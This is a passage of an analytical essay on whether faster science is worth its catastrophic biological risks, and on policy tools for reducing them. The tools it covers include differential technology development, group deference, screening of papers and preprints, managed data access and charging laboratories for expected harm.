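Clancy is also unsure that slowing science would help even if the experts are right. He gives a 50% chance that researchers have already made the necessary discoveries, in which case a pause would give up benefits without delaying the danger. He also gives a 50% chance that faster science would help end the danger sooner. Multiplying the remaining 50% in each case by the one in four chance that the experts are right leaves about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

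A 6% chance may still decide the question if the future is valuable enough. It would reduce the experts' 1 in 4,375 to about 1 in 70,000 and put the threshold at roughly 2,000 years of present welfare. This rough calculation leaves out cases where faster science prevents extinction, and including them would raise the threshold. Clancy declines to do such a calculation because he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond historical experience. He recommends promoting science and reducing its dangers as separate goals, with more weight on the first.

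### What AI adds to the biological forecasts

For a more specific study published in 2025, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of troubleshooting questions described earlier.

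Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it in April 2025, when the institute and SecureBio tested it. That does not prove the risk had reached 1.5%, because the experts were guessing what a test score would mean in practice. The later laboratory trial, in which AI gave novices no clear advantage, is another reason to be cautious about that figure.

Even if the experts were right, the extra 1.2 percentage points would be unlikely to reverse Clancy's result for ordinary deaths. His break-even risk of 0.13% equals about 10.5 million extra deaths a year. For a 1.2-point increase to cause that many on average, each epidemic would have to kill almost 900 million people. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI help for lone attackers might add 12,000 expected deaths a year, about 1/900 of the break-even number. Neither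 estimate resolves the question of extinction.

The experts in the 2025 study thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, they put the annual risk at 1.25%. With safeguards including closed model weights, defences against jailbreaking, and laws requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, their estimate fell to 0.4%. Those conditions have not been met. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and Harvard's Belfer Center reports that American screening rules do not bind all private DNA suppliers.

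### Would faster growth shorten the danger?

In Clancy's main model, science cannot end the time of perils. Some growth economists think it could, or that people would pay more for safety as they became richer.

Charles Jones published a model of this kind in 2016, which Clancy summarises. In the model, inventors can work either on ordinary products or on life-saving technologies. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare, but staying alive becomes more valuable because their lives are better. On Clancy's scale, giving up 1% of income lowers welfare by 0.01 units at any income. A year of life is worth 2 units to a person today and about 4.3 to someone ten times richer. A person today would therefore give up 1% of a year's income to avoid a 0.5% chance of losing that year, while the richer person would do so to avoid a 0.23% chance.

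In Jones's model, growth draws inventors away from safety but is not itself dangerous. A richer society therefore chooses to grow more slowly, provided the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough. The share of research spending that goes to health has risen, as he predicts. This is only indirect evidence about catastrophes, because someone who buys better medical care gets most of the benefit, whereas preventing a pandemic also protects people who don't pay for it.

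Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell allow growth to be dangerous. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a version of their formula for the risk of extinction at a given time:

m = m₀ × C^ε × x^β

C is consumption, x is the share of output that society consumes rather than sacrifices for safety, and m₀, ε and β are positive constants. If ε is 1 and β is 5, doubling consumption alone would double the risk, but society could cancel the increase by reducing the share it consumes from 95% to 83%. If richer societies make such sacrifices, the risk may rise at first and later fall, a pattern the authors call an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

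*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster growth can reduce the total risk even if it raises the risk in the short run. The argument is clearest for state risk, which comes from living with a given level of technology. Suppose a dangerous period has a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. If it lasts 100 years, the total chance is 9.5%, but if growth is twice as fast and the period lasts 50 years, the total chance is 4.9%.

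Transition risk comes from developing new technology, for example from a dangerous experiment. Doing the same experiment earlier doesn't change its risk. But if people do many experiments at once, they may have less time to learn from each, so doubling the pace could more than double the annual risk. The table adds a transition risk that rises with the square of the pace to the previous example:

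| Pace of progress | Years in danger | State risk per year | Transition risk per year | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 0.1% | 0.025% | 12% |
| Twice as fast | 50 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Four times as fast | 25 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 12% |
| Eight times as fast | 12.5 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 19% |

Some acceleration helps in this example, but too much is worse than none. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (December 2025 version) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually above zero and may be high. They write that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive" (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026)).

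Their case for acceleration depends on the assumptions that stagnation is dangerous and that progress leads to greater safety. In his original paper, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to safety research soon diminish. Faster growth would then only make the catastrophe happen sooner.

Wealth also helps only if a society can act on its preference for safety. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the original paper, objected that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. Growiec and Prettner add that the formula applies to an economy still under human control. According to Harris (2023), in *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection, that the original model ties risk to consumption when the worst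 dangers plausibly come from technology itself. A society that consumed less might then be no safer.

Some evidence suggests that science responds to danger. Clancy notes that American funding for infectious disease research rose sharply after AIDS appeared, and that about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 were about COVID-19. The tournament's experts also expected the annual risk of engineered pandemics to fall after 2050. But responding after the first attack would not help if that attack caused extinction.

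Faster science would shorten the time of perils only if the acceleration happened during that period. If science gained a year beforehand and then returned to its usual pace, the danger would start and end a year earlier but last just as long.

### Why the result does not transfer to one field

Clancy leaves out the risks from AI itself, partly because companies outside the academic system drive most of its progress, so we can't use his result to judge whether AI research is worth its risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include technological risks more generally, but their 2024 argument concerns growth that speeds up every sector equally. Speeding up only a dangerous field could lead to new weapons sooner without making society richer or better defended.

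Clancy also averages over all of science, including work on crops, batteries and cancer that does little to help anyone make a virus. Suppose a hazardous field accounts for 1% of the benefits of science but half of its effect on when the time of perils begins. The field's break-even risk would be one-fiftieth of that for science as a whole, or about 0.0026% a year in the realistic model. That is slightly above the superforecasters' estimate of 0.0021% and far below the experts' 0.0385%, so on the experts' figures the field would do more harm than good even without any chance of extinction. Clancy names gain-of-function research as a possible exception to his advice that funders can usually ignore catastrophic biological risk when deciding whether to speed up science.

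## How could a field grow with less danger?

Clancy advises promoting science and reducing its dangers separately, which leaves open how to reduce the dangers. Funders can change which research they pay for, and researchers can change who decides whether a risky project goes ahead. Journals and databases can limit what they release, and governments can make laboratories pay for the harm they might cause. Early measures can prevent more harm, but the people taking them know less. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg connects this to the "Collingridge dilemma", in which people are rarely aware of a technology when they could most easily influence it.

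### Paying for the defence first

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed the idea in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) examines when it could work in practice and describes three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology, such as the code locks added to American nuclear weapons in the 1960s, changes the dangerous technology itself. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine against a whole family of viruses, protects people without changing the source of the danger. A substitute, such as solar panels in place of coal, does the same job with less risk.

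Suppose a weapon is ten years away and the defence against it is fifteen years away, so people will be exposed for five years. If the whole field stops for two years, both dates move back and the gap stays the same. If funders instead bring the defence forward by three years and delay the weapon by two, both arrive in year 12 and the gap disappears. A funder who favours defences can therefore reduce the danger even while the field grows.

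Solar power is the best evidence that this kind of steering can work. Governments supported it for decades while it was too expensive to compete. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled, which amounts to an 89% drop after ten doublings. But people already want to buy the electricity that solar panels produce, while only governments would buy a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist.

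Encryption that resists quantum computers is a closer parallel. Cryptographers began designing it years before anyone could build a machine able to break existing codes. Because they started early, there was time to deal with the weakness that Anthropic's models found in 2026.

Protective research also has an advantage over restraint, because a useful project needs only one willing funder, while restraint fails unless everyone able to do the harmful act holds back. Sandberg points out that the unilateralist's curse becomes a blessing for useful projects, since a good defence rejected by nine funders can still go ahead if a tenth pays for it.

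Funders must be able to tell which technologies are protective, but the record of predicting how research will be used is discouraging. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to stop him publishing, and American engineers later used his book to design stealth bombers. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when a technology is defined partly by its danger, as with experiments to make a virus more transmissible, or when it improves in small steps. Prediction is hardest for tools with many uses, including much of AI.

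Protective technology can also fail because people don't use it. The American military resented the code locks, and some of the codes may have been set to a row of zeros.

### Von Neumann's objection

In *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician von Neumann (1955) argued that nobody could keep useful and harmful techniques apart for long. He had helped to develop nuclear weapons and was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He wrote that these techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He said military secrecy had kept them apart for "perhaps half a decade", and he expected any division of a technical subject into useful and harmful parts to fail within ten years.

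He also doubted that bans could work. Useful and harmful techniques are so close that a country could gain a military advantage by breaking a ban, so the ban would need worldwide enforcement. But a world authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if countries had already solved the problems that made the ban necessary. He recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" instead.

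Von Neumann's objection is strong against any plan that depends on permanent separation. It is weaker against differential technological development, which needs only a lead for defensive work. He accepted that a few years' gain could matter for military secrets. Five years might be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine, though no lead helps where no defence is possible, as may be true of mirror bacteria. His objection also remains strong when one result is both useful and harmful. For example, training with human feedback made AI systems easier to control and easier to sell, and no funder could have paid for only one of those effects.

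His pessimism about bans was partly mistaken. He expected countries to use climate control as a weapon once they had it, but in 1977 they agreed not to use weather modification for war. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them on the battlefield. However, both weapons were easy to ban because countries didn't much want them. Sandberg notes that weather modification was unreliable and that few countries wanted blinding lasers.

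### Will forbidden research go underground?

Research that loses its funding or becomes illegal may continue somewhere less visible. In 1996 Congress banned federal money for research that destroys human embryos, which stopped most federally funded work on embryonic stem cells. The field survived because private funders kept supporting it and some American states began paying for the research to keep it from moving abroad. The American ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research similarly doesn't stop other funders from supporting it.

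Sandberg compares many such bans and finds that they tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, few people want it, and one authority controls it. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply in small spaces and have strong reasons to do so. By this standard, a government could restrict the training of the largest AI models, which requires enormous data centres, more easily than stop someone modifying a model they had already downloaded. Pathogen research falls somewhere in between, because a level 4 laboratory is conspicuous but much genetic engineering needs only ordinary equipment.

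Bans also restrain scientists more than criminals. Laws against recreational drugs drastically reduced scientific research on them, while illegal producers kept inventing new ones. Researchers usually obey bans because they depend on grants, employers and publications. A ban on a dangerous line of research would prevent accidents and misjudgements by ordinary scientists more reliably than it would stop a terrorist. If Lipsitch and Inglesby were right about accidents, these mistakes could still account for most of the risk.

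### Letting the group decide

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which each person who could take or block an action alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias that the unilateralist's curse creates.

People can follow the principle by sharing evidence and arguments until they agree. This may be impossible if they don't know who else has made the same discovery, and it may be dangerous because telling the others could spread the information they are trying to protect. Alternatively, each person can demand stronger evidence before acting, as in the thresholds described earlier.

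The third way, which Bostrom and colleagues call moral deference, asks people to follow a rule about who decides even if they still think the decision is wrong. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that stops each person from acting alone would help, including one that leaves the decision to the tallest. The table uses the same model as before, with five people and an act whose true value is −1 if it is bad or +1 if it is good:

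| Rule | Chance that the bad act goes ahead | Chance that the good act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | Almost 100% |
| The tallest person decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |

Voting does well in this model because a wrong decision requires three mistakes. It would do much worse if all five people had the same training and made the same mistake. When people cannot hold a vote, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each person should act only if they think a majority would approve. They also suggest deferring to existing laws and customs, but national laws can move the problem from individuals to countries, where the most permissive country decides for the rest.

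Scientists have done something like this at least once. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the experiments. The field was small and the pause had a clear end, advantages that the fission agreement of 1939 did not have for long.

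It is also unclear who should vote. If only people able to do the work can vote, the result may favour going ahead, because those who thought the work was wrong may never have learned to do it. This is a particular problem in a growing field, which attracts people who believe in its goals. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone an act would affect, or everyone competent to judge it, but leave the question open.

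### The cost to dissent

A rule that restrains reckless people will also restrain people who are right when their colleagues are wrong. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed releasing them, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. One reply is that the vote should have included the public, many of whom would have wanted to know what the papers said.

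That reply is harder to use when the secret is how a weapon works. In the late 1970s the staff of The Progressive, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates and published it. They thought that nuclear secrecy left decisions to a small elite, and that exposing that secrecy was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Four governments are thought to have known the secret, and all had kept it, but the staff objected to those governments deciding for everyone else.

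The principle is easiest to defend when an act is irreversible and the people deciding have no shared interest in one answer, and hardest to defend inside an organisation that profits from continuing. An employee who thinks an AI company is hiding a danger will usually be outnumbered by colleagues whose salaries depend on the product, so their disagreement is weak evidence that the employee is wrong. The employee could still follow the principle by taking the concern to a regulator, who can judge it without publishing the dangerous details.

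### Screening papers and preprints

Journals have had procedures for spotting dangerous manuscripts since 2003, but they rarely use them to reject papers. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, cite a 2012 survey of 127 life sciences journals in which none reported rejecting a paper on biosecurity grounds. One possible reason is that dangerous papers are rare. Another, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, is that reviewers expect critics to prove a paper's risks but usually assume its benefits.

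Preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, make screening harder. The biology server bioRxiv checks submissions for material that might threaten health or security, but its screeners work quickly and see the paper only after the research is finished. An author whose paper is turned down can submit it elsewhere, as happened with the horsepox paper. If an author submitted a dangerous paper to three servers, and each had an independent 90% chance of stopping it, there would be a 27% chance that at least one posted it.

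In *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, Smith and Sandbrink (2022) warn that sharing code, data and protocols can add to the risk even when the paper reveals little. Because preprints weaken checks at publication, Smith and Sandbrink favour assessing risks earlier. Some scientists already register their plans publicly before starting an experiment, to discourage selective reporting, and reviewers could consider the dangers at that stage. However, registration is voluntary for most laboratory work, and a public plan for a dangerous experiment could itself be an information hazard.

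A deeper objection is that sorting papers one by one reflects a misunderstanding of how science works. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology), Sam Weiss Evans argues that science is a social system in which funding, training and careers determine which questions people ask. His example is the researchers who used a drug-discovery model to find toxic molecules. They had worked with neurotoxins for years but had not considered that someone could misuse their models until a security conference invited them to speak. A reviewer with a list of dangerous pathogens would have had no reason to examine their earlier papers.

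Evans wants security to be part of students' training and of grant review. The Joint Genome Institute, a US government laboratory, already includes security and ethics specialists among its reviewers. Adding outside specialists might have helped with mirror bacteria, where the missing experts were immunologists. But Evans offers no evidence yet that such panels catch more dangers, and he proposes treating them as experiments whose results funders should record. If all research is potentially dual-use, reviewers also need a way to decide where to spend their time, so they would probably still keep lists of known dangers.

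### Publishing the finding but not the details

Managed access is a compromise between publishing a result and withholding it. The best-known example is an October 2025 paper in *Science* by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues from Microsoft and several DNA companies and biosecurity groups. They studied the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders, which compares each requested sequence with known dangerous ones. They used AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, entirely on computers, and found that the software missed many of them.

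The team privately warned suppliers and software developers, and the developers improved their programs before the paper appeared. The improved software caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to remain harmful. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory to check whether they would work, so the danger from the other 3% is uncertain.

Anyone can read the paper, but IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and methods. Researchers who want them must say who they are and what they plan to do, and IBBIS requires stronger reasons for access to more sensitive material. This arrangement lets other specialists check the work without giving everyone the altered sequences. It is more selective than OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which delayed access for almost everyone.

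Screening improved measurably because the team warned the developers, which it could have done without managed access. Nobody can tell whether the restrictions have prevented an attack. The case was also unusually favourable, because a few companies could install a fix, as they would for a software flaw. Screening still has gaps, because some suppliers are not required to do it and laboratories can increasingly make DNA on their own machines.

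### Grading biological data

In February 2026, Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and other researchers proposed in *Science* that databases sort biological data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would remain open. The strictest controls would apply to new data from which an AI model could learn how changes to a virus affect dangerous properties such as transmissibility. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) also recommends graded access to high-risk datasets, with records of who used them, and agreed criteria for delaying the publication of sensitive details or removing them from papers.

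The case of Evo 2 suggests that excluding data from one model does little if the data are public and other people can add them. Grading can't withdraw data that are already public, so its value depends on how much the most dangerous future models would need measurements that nobody has yet made. It would also hinder scientists who use the same measurements to design vaccines and recognise dangerous variants.

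No government had put the five levels into general use, so there is no evidence of their effect on misuse. Medical databases have long restricted access to people's genetic records while supporting a great deal of research, which suggests controls need not stop a field. But those restrictions mainly protect privacy. A leak of genetic records harms the people whose records it exposes, whereas one leaked copy of a dangerous dataset could defeat the whole purpose of restricting it.

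### Who controls the censors?

Anyone with the power to withhold dangerous research could also use that power to hide embarrassing findings. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, accept that governments should sometimes restrict a result, such as an easy way to make something as deadly as smallpox. But they warn that authoritarian governments regularly justify censorship by calling speech they dislike dangerous. A regulator who only has to decide that the harms of publication outweigh the benefits could justify almost any restriction.

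Letting scientists decide what to publish also has problems. They may lack the secret intelligence needed to judge a threat, and publication helps their careers. In 2005 an American advisory board unanimously approved a paper about reconstructing the 1918 flu virus. The editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it.

American law gives the government little control over such papers. A 1985 presidential directive generally leaves basic research free of restrictions unless the government classifies it. In 2016 the advisory board said the government has no authority to order changes to a publication it does not own or control. These limits protect scientists from political interference, but stopping a dangerous paper may then depend on its authors.

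Evans and colleagues look to institutions that make censors accountable. A narrow definition of what can be restricted, published reasons and a right of appeal would fit this approach. The objection applies less to managed access than to a ban, because other experts can still test the claim. Managed access could still favour well-known universities over researchers elsewhere, and an organisation that controls access to research about itself could exclude its critics.

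### Making research pay for its expected harm

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. In 2007, for example, foot-and-mouth disease escaped through badly maintained drains at a laboratory site in Pirbright, England. The government paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that a particular party had been negligent.

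Farquhar and colleagues propose adding the expected cost of such harm to the price of a grant. Reviewers would not have to put a number on the benefits of an experiment, which are much harder to estimate than its risks. They would compare its scientific promise with its full cost, as they already do with salaries and equipment. The expected cost is

chance of the harm × cost if it happens

Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, and a $1 million project has a one in 10 million chance of starting one. The project's expected harm is $1 million, so its full cost is $2 million. A safer way to study the same question costs $1.5 million and has almost no chance of starting a pandemic. Today the risky project looks $500,000 cheaper, but the safer one would be cheaper if projects were charged for their expected harm.

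The charge also gives teams a reason to take precautions. If the first team spent $200,000 to make an accident ten times less likely, the project's expected harm would fall to $100,000 and its full cost to $1.3 million, making it the cheaper project again. Unlike a review of each paper, the charge accounts for the size of the field, because doubling the number of equally risky projects would double the total charged.

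It is hard to agree on the chance of harm. If the damage is again assumed to be $10 trillion, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates imply a charge of $1 billion to $10 billion a year for one laboratory working on a dangerous flu virus, which would close it. Fouchier's estimate implies about $300 a year. A formula can't settle that disagreement, but whoever used it to set the charge would have to choose an estimate and defend it.

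Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to set the price. The law could make laboratories liable for accidents even without negligence and require them to buy insurance. Insurers would have a reason to investigate the risk, because they would lose money if they set the price too low. Alternatively, a public body could estimate the risk and collect the charge. Its estimate could include deliberate misuse, for which it may be impossible to hold a laboratory liable afterwards.

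Insurance works poorly for the worst disasters, because no insurer could pay for a pandemic. The American nuclear industry handles a similar problem by limiting liability, and its operators jointly cover more than $10 billion. If a limit of $10 billion applied to the $10 trillion pandemic, the expected payout on the first project would fall from $1 million to $1,000, and the laboratory would have almost no reason to spend $200,000 on precautions. A public charge therefore suits pandemics better, though insurance can still cover accidents like the one at Pirbright.

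Charges could also make laboratories hide accidents. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers to raise prices after a report, though insurers then couldn't use some of the best evidence about which laboratories are careless. Another objection, an ethical one, is that an expected cost treats a one in a million chance of a billion deaths as equal to a thousand certain deaths. *Gain-of-Function Research* points out that it is not obviously irrational to give losses extra weight, and someone who did so would want a higher charge for the one in a million chance.

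I found no country that prices research this way. The proposal would not necessarily shrink a field, because its proponents suggest increasing research budgets to cover the charges, so that money moves from dangerous projects to safer ones.

### When the research is never published

Many dangerous projects never reach a journal, including secret weapons programmes and much of the work inside AI companies. Some measures still work in these cases because they act on money, materials or liability:

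| Measure | Effect on research that nobody publishes |
|---|---|
| Funding defences | Works if the defence is general, since defenders may not know the details of the threat |
| Withdrawing funds | Works only if the project needs that funder's money |
| Deferring to a group | Works among people who know about the project |
| Screening papers and preprints | None |
| Managed access and data grading | Can deny a secret project new data from outside, but does not control what it discovers |
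| Screening DNA orders | Works unless the project makes its own DNA or finds a supplier that does not screen |
| Charging for expected harm | Works only if the insurer or public body knows about the project and can inspect it |

Fewer of these measures would work on AI companies. Withdrawing public research money would barely affect them, and there is no equivalent of a DNA order when a company trains a model on its own computers. A charge for expected harm could still apply, because the companies are large, visible and able to pay. But an insurer would need to see the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report, and would probably refuse to cover a company that withheld it.
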